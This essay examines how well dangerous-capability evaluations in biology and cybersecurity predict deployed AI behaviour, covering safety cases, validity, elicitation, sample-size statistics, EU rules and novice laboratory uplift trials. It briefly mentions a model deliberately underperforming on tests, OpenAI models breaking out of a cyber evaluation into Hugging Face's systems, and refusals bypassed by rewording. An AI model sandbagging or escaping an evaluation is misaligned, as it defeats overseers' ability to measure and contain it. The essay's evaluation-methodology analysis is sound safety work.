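# Do dangerous-capability evaluations predict what AI systems do in deployment?

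## What do dangerous-capability evaluations measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and outside auditors and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run them too. The tests exist because developers train a large model on a great deal of data, without building each ability separately, and have to find out afterwards what it can do.

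Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed using evaluation results to decide whether to go on training a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell governments and the public, and how heavily to guard it. These decisions depend on what the system would do in deployment, meaning any use outside the test, whether by the public, customers, the developer's own staff or attackers. The score records only what one version of a system did on a particular set of tasks with particular tools. How well it predicts what the system does in deployment depends a good deal on the kind of test.

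### The main kinds of test

The simplest evaluations are question sets, in which a model answers written questions and a program or an expert marks the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several in biology, including one on laboratory protocols and one on troubleshooting virology experiments. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.) Question sets measure little beyond knowledge and some reasoning.

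In an agent task, the model uses software tools over many steps. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the firm Sequitur Research asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and to design checks on its own results. The usual cybersecurity version is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a prepared program to retrieve hidden text.

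A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. A typical exercise might give the model an ordinary employee's account on one machine and ask it to reach a database several machines away. The model has to carry out in sequence steps that a capture-the-flag exercise usually tests one at a time.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for harmful abilities in whatever way they think might work, without a fixed set of questions and answers. Before the release of GPT-4, for instance, red-teamers tested whether it could help someone buy certain chemical compounds. Some recent exercises have more structure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes Anthropic's account of one in which teams worked on biology scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished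 within 16 hours without the model, a claim that rests on their own judgement. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Human uplift studies replace that judgement with a comparison. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers usually measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the system. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for people with only the internet. If 10 in 100 people had succeeded with the internet alone, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34 in 100 succeeded with the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*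 (2026) points out that OpenAI has also used "uplift" for gains between one model version and the next.

The more realistic tests tend to be slow and expensive. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are still uncommon beyond basic red-teaming. Much of the evidence behind release decisions therefore comes from tests without human users.

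### From a score to a decision

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a cyber example in enough detail to show where the argument relies on assumptions.

They start from a threat model, an explicit account of who would cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. In this one, a technically minded person without security expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker. Goemans and colleagues assume that this is among the easiest routes to serious harm, so a model that cannot help with it is unlikely to help with anything worse. They defend this assumption only for familiar kinds of attack, and rely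 on monitoring after release for new kinds. Developers have begun to state the assumption openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the claims in its argument about misalignment.

Evaluators then choose a proxy task, a safe or cheap task that stands in for the harmful one. They cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so the template uses capture-the-flag exercises. This assumes that a system that fails the exercise would also fail the attack. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) object in *Declare and Justify* that another route to the attack may not require the tested skill, and that an AI system acting on its own might find routes no human would think of.

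The evaluators then score the model. Suppose it does no better on the exercises than the apprentice-level baseline. To conclude that the model is no more capable than an apprentice, one has to assume that the evaluators got as much out of it as a real attacker would. Drawing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, more tools, a larger computing budget and further training. One also has to assume that the baseline reflects what actual apprentices can do.

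The developer compares the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Goemans and colleagues defined their threshold in words rather than numbers because, they argued, nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for these systems. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold is also verbal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. A developer that uses such a threshold assumes that serious danger begins at about the level described.

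Finally, the developer decides on release or safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards. In biology, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (the company's CB-1 level) but not with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. This last step assumes that the safeguards will hold against the people who actually try to get round them.

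The link between score and threshold seems to be the least explicit part of the chain. For CB-2, Anthropic relied on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had already considered disqualifying. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision not to trigger the same threshold for the later Mythos 5.2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered it. The complaint seems fair, because without such a number an outsider can check the tests but not the decision.

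### Capability, propensity and harm

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when someone tries hard to make it do so, from "alignment evaluations", which test its propensity, or what it tends to do. An obedient model that helps a terrorist is dangerous without being misaligned, and a model that ignores its instructions can lack the skill to do much damage.

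Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports tests of both capability and propensity. In the capability test, Anthropic measured how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign in simulation. It used a variant with reduced safety training so that refusals would not hide the skill. In a separate test of propensity, Opus 5.5 ran as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards and refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It would be a mistake to combine the two results into a forecast of influence campaigns.

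Realised harm is the damage that actually occurs, and it requires more than a capable model. CSIS describes the requirements as rungs on a ladder. A state, a criminal group or a lone novice already has some of them (money, materials, expertise, access), and the AI system adds others. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but it does not supply the centrifuges. The same capability can therefore make a large difference to a well-equipped laboratory and none to a novice. Occasionally all the conditions for harm are present at once, as in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cyber evaluation and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. More often a capability exists for some time before anyone with the means and the motive uses it, so a period without harm after release is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

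### Four kinds of validity

Researchers have standard terms for the ways a result can fail to support a claim. The study of virus-recovery protocols can illustrate all of them.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the capability its designers claim it measures. The study scored written protocols, which fits the claim that the model helps non-experts write protocols. Those scores are doubtful evidence that it helps them recover a virus, because the study did not score handling skill, materials or repeated troubleshooting.

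Internal validity is the extent to which a study can show that access to the model caused the difference between the groups. Random assignment helps but does not guarantee it. Some people in the internet-only group might secretly use a chatbot, or the provider might update the model partway through the study. *Principles and Guidelines* lists both as threats to trials of this kind.

External validity is how well a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings, systems and times. The 4.7 figure might be smaller for trained virologists, who need less help, or larger with a newer model.

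*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines ecological validity as the part of external validity that concerns natural, real-world settings. Someone planning an attack, for example, would have no organisers or set exercise, would need real materials, and would have reason to fear discovery. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats ecological validity as a separate question, whether the test setting approximates deployment, but the concern is the same.

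Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. Even a perfectly randomised study of protocol writing does not show whether AI helps people carry out the laboratory work. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI access on completing a multistage task.

### How deployment can differ from the test

Deployment can depart from the tested conditions in at least six ways:

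- The task may be different. A real intrusion contains steps that the proxy leaves out, or offers a shortcut around the step that the proxy tests.
- The physical setting may change, most obviously from a screen to a laboratory bench.
- The user may be more or less skilled than the people in the study, or may be a whole organisation.
- The system configuration may change. A released product can have tools, memory and safeguards that the tested model lacked, and an attacker may find a way past the safeguards. Most current assessments also examine a single model in isolation, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes, while deployed systems increasingly work with other agents.
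- Time passes. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly.
- The risk area may be different. Cyber operations take place entirely on computers, and biology does not, so progress in one is an uncertain guide to progress in the other.

"Cross-domain" here covers all six, although many people would use it only for the last.

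### False reassurance and false alarm

A test can give false reassurance, by suggesting that a system cannot do something dangerous that it can do in deployment, or a false alarm, by suggesting a danger that does not exist outside the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how both errors occur in ordinary benchmarks, where a capable agent can fail a task because of an incidental obstacle and an agent without the underlying ability can do well.

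A cyber benchmark illustrates the first error. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) recount that GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities in one class of software vulnerability. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Treating the 5% as a ceiling would have badly underestimated the model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. They add that evaluators could in principle assess misuse by people, if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do.

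A falsely reassuring evaluation result can lead a developer to release a model with weak safeguards or protect it too little against theft. Some of these mistakes are hard to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but it cannot do this after publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because other people will have copies.

A single false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, but it still does harm. Safeguards block legitimate biologists and security staff along with attackers, and the defenders may need the tools most. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards while it worked to make its classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) flag harmless use less often. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter safety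 requirements slow its releases. These examples give some idea of the effects a false alarm would have, though they don't show that either company raised one.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that development should stop if a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. This position treats false reassurance as a much worse error than a false alarm. It seems most persuasive for irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a model that may be close to a catastrophic threshold. It is less persuasive for a limited release that the developer can monitor and withdraw.

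Experience after release does not easily show whether an evaluation overstated or understated the danger. If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or there may have been nothing to stop. A falsely reassuring result can go unnoticed until someone with enough skill and determination tries what the test seemed to rule out.

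## When does a test result justify a conclusion about deployment?

A developer that wants to release a model with ordinary safeguards usually argues that the model cannot do the harm because it failed the proxy task. Someone who wants restrictions argues that a model that passed the task can do the harm. The two arguments need different premises in addition to the score, and a test that supports one well may be nearly useless for the other.

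### Arguing from failure

Written out in full, the argument from failure (a "rule-out") goes as follows:

1. The system failed the proxy task when the evaluators tried it.
2. If the system could do the proxy task, the evaluators would have got it to do so. (Elicitation was adequate.)
3. Any system that could cause the harm could also do the proxy task. (The proxy is necessary for the harm.)
4. So the system cannot cause the harm.

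Evaluators can easily assume, without noticing the mistake, that a harm requires the capability they tested. Suppose they are worried about an intrusion into an electricity company, so they test whether a model can write code that exploits a flaw in a prepared program. The model fails every time. After release, a criminal asks the same model to write a message to the company's help desk, posing as an employee who is locked out of an account, and the help desk resets the password. The test accurately measured the model's ability to write exploits, but the intrusion did not require one. The evaluators could add a test of impersonation, but it would not cover other routes that nobody has thought of.

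Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify the necessity premise for misuse by people if they understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They don't think evaluators could justify it for a system acting on its own.

One partial remedy is to test more basic skills. Almost any intruder has to make sense of an unfamiliar network, so a model that cannot do this would perform poorly on most routes to an intrusion. But capable models pass basic tests. The developer then has to argue from failure on harder tasks, and it is less certain that every route to the harm requires the skills those tasks test.

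How hard evaluators must try depends on the threat. For misuse, they can have advantages over attackers, such as a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these advantages disappear if attackers obtain the weights. The argument therefore assumes that the weights are protected from theft. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators can match a state with specialists and a large budget. For a system acting on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, which is harder still if it deliberately underperforms. A model that falls a little short on several component skills could also learn what it lacks from material it reads during the task.

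*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) suggests a way to measure how well elicitation works. Evaluators run their procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and record how often it brings the capability out. They also need the success rate for a model of acceptable risk. If the procedure succeeds 90% of the time on the dangerous model and 10% on the acceptable one, a single failure on a new model divides the odds that it is dangerous by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate. Measuring it seems to take modest resources, and without it a reader has little basis for weighing a failed attempt.

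### Arguing from success

An argument from success (a "rule-in") has a stronger starting point than an argument from failure, because a system that has done something can do it. The success must still reflect the skill in question, rather than a leaked answer or a scoring error. The proxy must also be close to sufficient for the harm, meaning that the people in the threat model could manage the rest.

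Whether a proxy is sufficient depends on the threat model. Good answers to written questions about virology may be nearly enough to show that a model could help a trained team that lacks one piece of design knowledge, but not that it could help a novice.

Some evidence supports a conclusion about real-world systems with almost no extra assumptions. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so concluding that they could breach a real company's systems doesn't require assuming that success in a simulation would carry over. A claim about better-defended targets, such as a power grid, would still need a further assumption.

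Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. The model should get a similar score on other questions from that set. But real tasks do not come from the set, so its performance on them could be worse, or considerably better if an unrestricted setting allows approaches that the evaluators never tried.

Difficult, realistic exercises can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing one doesn't rule the capability out, because the model may have failed on a detail that an attacker could avoid. Easy tests of basic skills are better for ruling a capability out, but passing one is very little evidence that the model has it.

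### How much a clean result can show

A model that can produce a harmful result may do so once in a hundred attempts or once in a million. The arguments so far have not distinguished between these cases. Kaur sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from test results: enough trials, inputs that represent deployment, and performance that generalises beyond the items tested.

The arithmetic of sample size is short. Let *p* be the chance of a harmful result on each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

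(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, which gives ***p* ≈ 3/*n***. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of adversarial prompts, has 520 items. If a model gives no harmful answers in 520 trials, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That result is compatible with between zero and about 5,700 harmful answers in a million similar requests after release. Evaluators would need about 300,000 trials without a harmful answer to lower the bound to one in 100,000.

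Results are less certain for long agent tasks, because evaluators can often run only a few attempts. Ten failures in ten independent attempts leave a 95% upper confidence bound of about 26% on the success rate. The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small samples. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

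A test that finds no harmful answers is more useful when the harm would be common. A model that answers harmfully 1% of the time would get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer only about 0.5% of the time. Kaur uses cases like this to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The argument seems right for frequent misbehaviour but does not offer much reassurance about rare, catastrophic misbehaviour. Kaur assumes the harm rates in these calculations rather than measuring them, and does not claim to know whether any particular weapons risk is common or rare.

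The formula also assumes independent trials, but test-writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 2%.

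Published figures can leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can estimate the rate per prompt (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not the rate per response, even though users receive individual responses.

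A larger sample does not make up for unrepresentative inputs. If a model gives harmful answers only in a language that the test left out, evaluators could run 300,000 trials in English, see no harmful answers, and learn nothing about the failure rate in that language. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real conversations. On one measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real queries, so the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary use. They may still resemble attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack prompts to compare them with.

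Whether a test result generalises depends on what the model has learned. A model may refuse a dangerous request in its usual wording but answer when the user puts it in the past tense, in another language or in code. Published attacks have exploited all of these. A clean score on familiar wordings is therefore evidence only of how the model responds to those wordings. Kaur recommends that developers also report results on kinds of attack they held back from development, which would show how far the score depends on the model recognising attacks it has seen before.

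### From the test's mix of cases to the real one

Even a well-measured overall rate may not apply to deployment, because evaluators deliberately include far more hostile requests than a released system receives. One can correct for this by dividing use into types of situation:

**deployment rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ**

Here *r* is the rate of harmful results within a type, and *w* is that type's share of use. The shares add up to one. The following figures are invented:

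| Type of request | Harmful results within the type | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 50% | 98.9% |
| Sensitive but legitimate | 0.1% | 30% | 1% |
| Deliberate attack | 5% | 20% | 0.1% |

The overall rate is 1.03% in the test and 0.006% in real use. A forecast based on the test rate would therefore be too high by a factor of about 170.

Now suppose the developer opens the system to anonymous users, and attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of use, replacing ordinary requests. The overall rate becomes 0.051%. It would also be 0.051% if attacks stayed at 0.1% of use but the attackers shared a new technique that works half the time. In the first case, only the shares have changed, so the developer can update the forecast from usage records without running another test. In the second, the rate for one type of use has changed, so the old test results are out of date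 and someone has to measure it again.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies a more sophisticated version of this correction to the different problem of estimating how people would rate a system's answers when the raters and answers in the study differ from those in deployment. The method gives more weight to cases that are underrepresented in the study and uses a model to predict the missing ratings. The estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. The method assumes that the same kind of rater would give the same kind of answer the same ratings in both settings. This corresponds to the assumption of fixed rates within types.

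That assumption is less likely to hold for dangerous capabilities than for ratings of helpfulness. Attackers look for the type of request with the highest success rate and use it more, so their behaviour changes both the shares and the rates. Broad types can also hide such changes. If "deliberate attack" covers both amateurs and experts, an influx of experts will look like a change in the rate for that type. Reweighting also can't account for a type that is missing from the test, because there is no result for it.

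### When harm takes several steps

Many threat models describe a sequence in which every step has to succeed. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If an AI system raises one step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.8⁴ × 0.95, or 39%. An evaluation of that step alone would show a gain of 15 percentage points, but the chance of completing the whole sequence rises by only six.

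Improving a single step can greatly raise the success rate of a whole sequence if that step is the bottleneck. If four steps already stand at 95% and the fifth at 20%, the sequence succeeds 16% of the time. Raising the weak step to 80% takes the total to 65%. Evaluators therefore need to know how often people succeed at the other steps before they can say how much an improvement in one step would raise the total. The sequence also cannot succeed more often than its weakest necessary step.

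Multiplying the success rates for each step is often misleading, because the steps may depend on one another. The skill that gets a group through one step can also help with the rest. Suppose half the groups attempting a five-step task are expert and succeed at every step, and the other half succeed at each step 60% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 80%, so multiplying predicts that 33% of groups will complete the task, but 54% do.

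Repeated attempts can matter even more. If people can try each of the five steps twice, with an independent 80% chance each time, the success rate per step rises to 96% and the total to 82%. Dependence between steps can also lower the total, for instance when an unnoticed mistake in one step spoils the later ones, or when noisy early attempts alert the defenders. If the steps aren't independent, the chance of completing all five at 80% each could in principle be anything from zero to 80%. Only an end-to-end test shows how the steps combine in the conditions tested.

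### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety chapter.

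Companies that sign commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity requires results to be "suitably calibrated" to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. The definition suggests that a developer might show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions and how diverse it is. It sets no margin of error, and results can count as valid without being compared with what happens after release. A developer could document the differences carefully and still not know how much they affect the model's behaviour.

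The provisions on elicitation are more concrete. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the misusers in the relevant scenario and give the model tools and software like those it will have in expected use. These duties closely match the premises of a rule-out. They apply to the full risk assessment a developer carries out before putting a model on the market, not to the lighter checks in between.

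The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation when a model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and must have no materially different risk scenario and no known differences that would materially raise the risk. Small capability gains are acceptable if they do not materially raise the risk. This is sensible for minor updates, but it applies a conclusion about one model to another, and depends on lightweight benchmarks detecting the changes that affect risk.

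Earlier work had also emphasized validity. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed that evaluations under the Act aim for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. They wrote that no standards for quality existed at the time. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) then collected practices for benchmarks and human uplift studies, from design to documentation.

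According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some of the requests concerned independent evaluations and monitoring after release. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

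### Deciding when transfer is uncertain

Often a model passes too many proxy tasks for its developer to convincingly rule out a dangerous capability, but passing those tasks is far from enough to show that the model has it. AI companies have increasingly dealt with this by treating the model as though it had crossed the capability threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of the weights. It had not established that the model met the capability threshold for those protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability as a precaution.

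OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra show the difference between failing to rule out a capability and confirming it. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it said that the model had reached it. A precautionary classification, which is based on a failure to rule out a capability, is good evidence that the developer could not show the model to be safe under its own policy. It is much weaker evidence that the model can cause the harm the policy covers, and people who cite such classifications as demonstrations of danger are misreading them.

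Kaur's rule is that if deploying an unsafe model would be *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a cautious developer should deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. If *L* is 100, the highest acceptable probability that the model is unsafe is about 1%. If the odds are even before testing, the test must reduce them a hundredfold. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with this much confidence takes 915 trials without harm. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes about 92,000.

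The case for precaution is that, for a catastrophic harm, *L* may be far above 100, and the tests that would justify confidence may be too large to run. The Code's recitals also recognise a role for the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Barnett and Thiergart go further and propose halting development when the assumptions behind the tests are unjustified. They also think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so their rule would presumably stop much present-day development.

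One can reasonably argue that precaution overstates the risk. A developer may say it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability because its tests are poor, not because the model has the capability. Success on one step of an attack may add little to the chance of completing the whole attack. If evaluators assume the most capable attacker, the easiest route and no effective defences, the combined scenario can be much less likely than any one of those assumptions. Safeguards based on that scenario burden legitimate users just as much, however unlikely it is.

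Much of this disagreement is about *L*, which depends on the decision. Extra monitoring of a hosted model is a comparatively small burden, so a small probability of danger can justify it. Halting development is a much larger burden and needs a higher probability of danger or a much worse harm. Precautionary classification seems well suited to the less burdensome measures. It would be more informative if developers also stated in advance which results would lead them to lift the classification. Otherwise, a model could keep it indefinitely without anyone learning whether the original concern was correct.

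## Do biology test scores predict what novices can do in a laboratory?

By early 2025, AI models were scoring higher than virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. These scores do not establish whether a model can help an untrained person do the work, which matters more for biological weapons because someone has to handle the materials. Researchers have studied this using written questions, written plans, and people working at a laboratory bench. In these studies, having a model helped people much less at the bench than on the written questions.

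### Models and experts on the Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the respondent must pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The experts who provided the human baseline averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

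OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reports that its Claude models went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

These results show that models can correctly answer many questions about practical virology, at least when the problem has already been described in a virologist's terms. The implications for novices are less clear. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very ambiguous. It gives the VCT more weight than other benchmarks because the questions are difficult and test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. But a novice still has to ask the right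 questions, recognise bad answers and carry out the good ones.

### Novices answering the questions themselves

Zhang and colleagues tested part of this by giving people eight sets of tasks. Six were written questions, including the VCT and a similar test on human pathogens, and the other two involved programming or longer problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, each either with models or with only the internet. Participants with models could choose among several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

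Models gave novices a large gain in accuracy, from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio and somewhat overstates the gain. On the VCT, novices averaged 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three task sets that had expert scores.

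Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25% and a model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the scores were 42% and 61%. Many novices evidently failed to get the best available answer from the model, or got it and then changed it. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But some participants had found questions from that set posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so this result may be unreliable.

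Models gave no measurable help on one of the longer tasks, a virology design problem. Participants scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed much of the work a model could have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The study's main weakness is that its results on written questions come from only ten people. Each answered many questions, so the results give a fairly good estimate of how much models helped those ten, but a poorer estimate of how much models help novices in general. The participants also knew whether they had a model, as in any study of this kind.

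When participants with access to models said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. A confident mistake affects only one question on a written test, but in a laboratory it could waste days of work before anyone notices, and the novice might not know which step went wrong.

### Writing protocols and plans

Writing a whole protocol or plan is closer to a real project, because the parts have to fit together. In the study of virus-recovery protocols described earlier, access to a model had about as large an effect as it did in Zhang and colleagues' study.

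Developers have run smaller trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it reviewed.

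By 2026, Anthropic was also testing whether its models could help people who already had expertise. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on "creative biology". *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary named after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, reports results from the later card for Claude Mythos Preview. More than a dozen experts probed the model and gave its uplift a median rating of 2 out of 4. They thought it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. In the protocol trial, participants' work averaged 4.3 critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

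The summary also gives the average number of critical failures for two earlier models, 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for its successor, Opus 4.6. People apparently did worse with the newer model. It may have been less helpful for this task, but it seems at least as likely that differences between participants moved the average by one failure. The improvement to 4.3 is not much larger, so I would not put much weight on the trend.

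These trials show that a model can improve a plan without making it good enough. They can't show how much the remaining mistakes would matter in practice, because a person in a laboratory might find and correct some of them and would certainly make others.

### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience in biology. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Over about three days, each worked in a laboratory to try to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin.

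On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The total without it is unclear, because the paper reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but gives the total as three.

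Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the success rates do not measure what novices can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it was too small for statistically significant results. The observations may be its most useful findings. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers saw less of this with o1, although its long answers slowed people down.

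### The Active Site trial

The strongest evidence comes from a much larger trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants, about four in five of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half came from biological fields.

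The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first got four hours of training in using language models. The first group could use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. The second group could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email and messaging to keep outside experts from helping.

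Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately (micropipetting)
- growing human cells (cell culture)
- assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning)
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring a quantity of RNA

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together model the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

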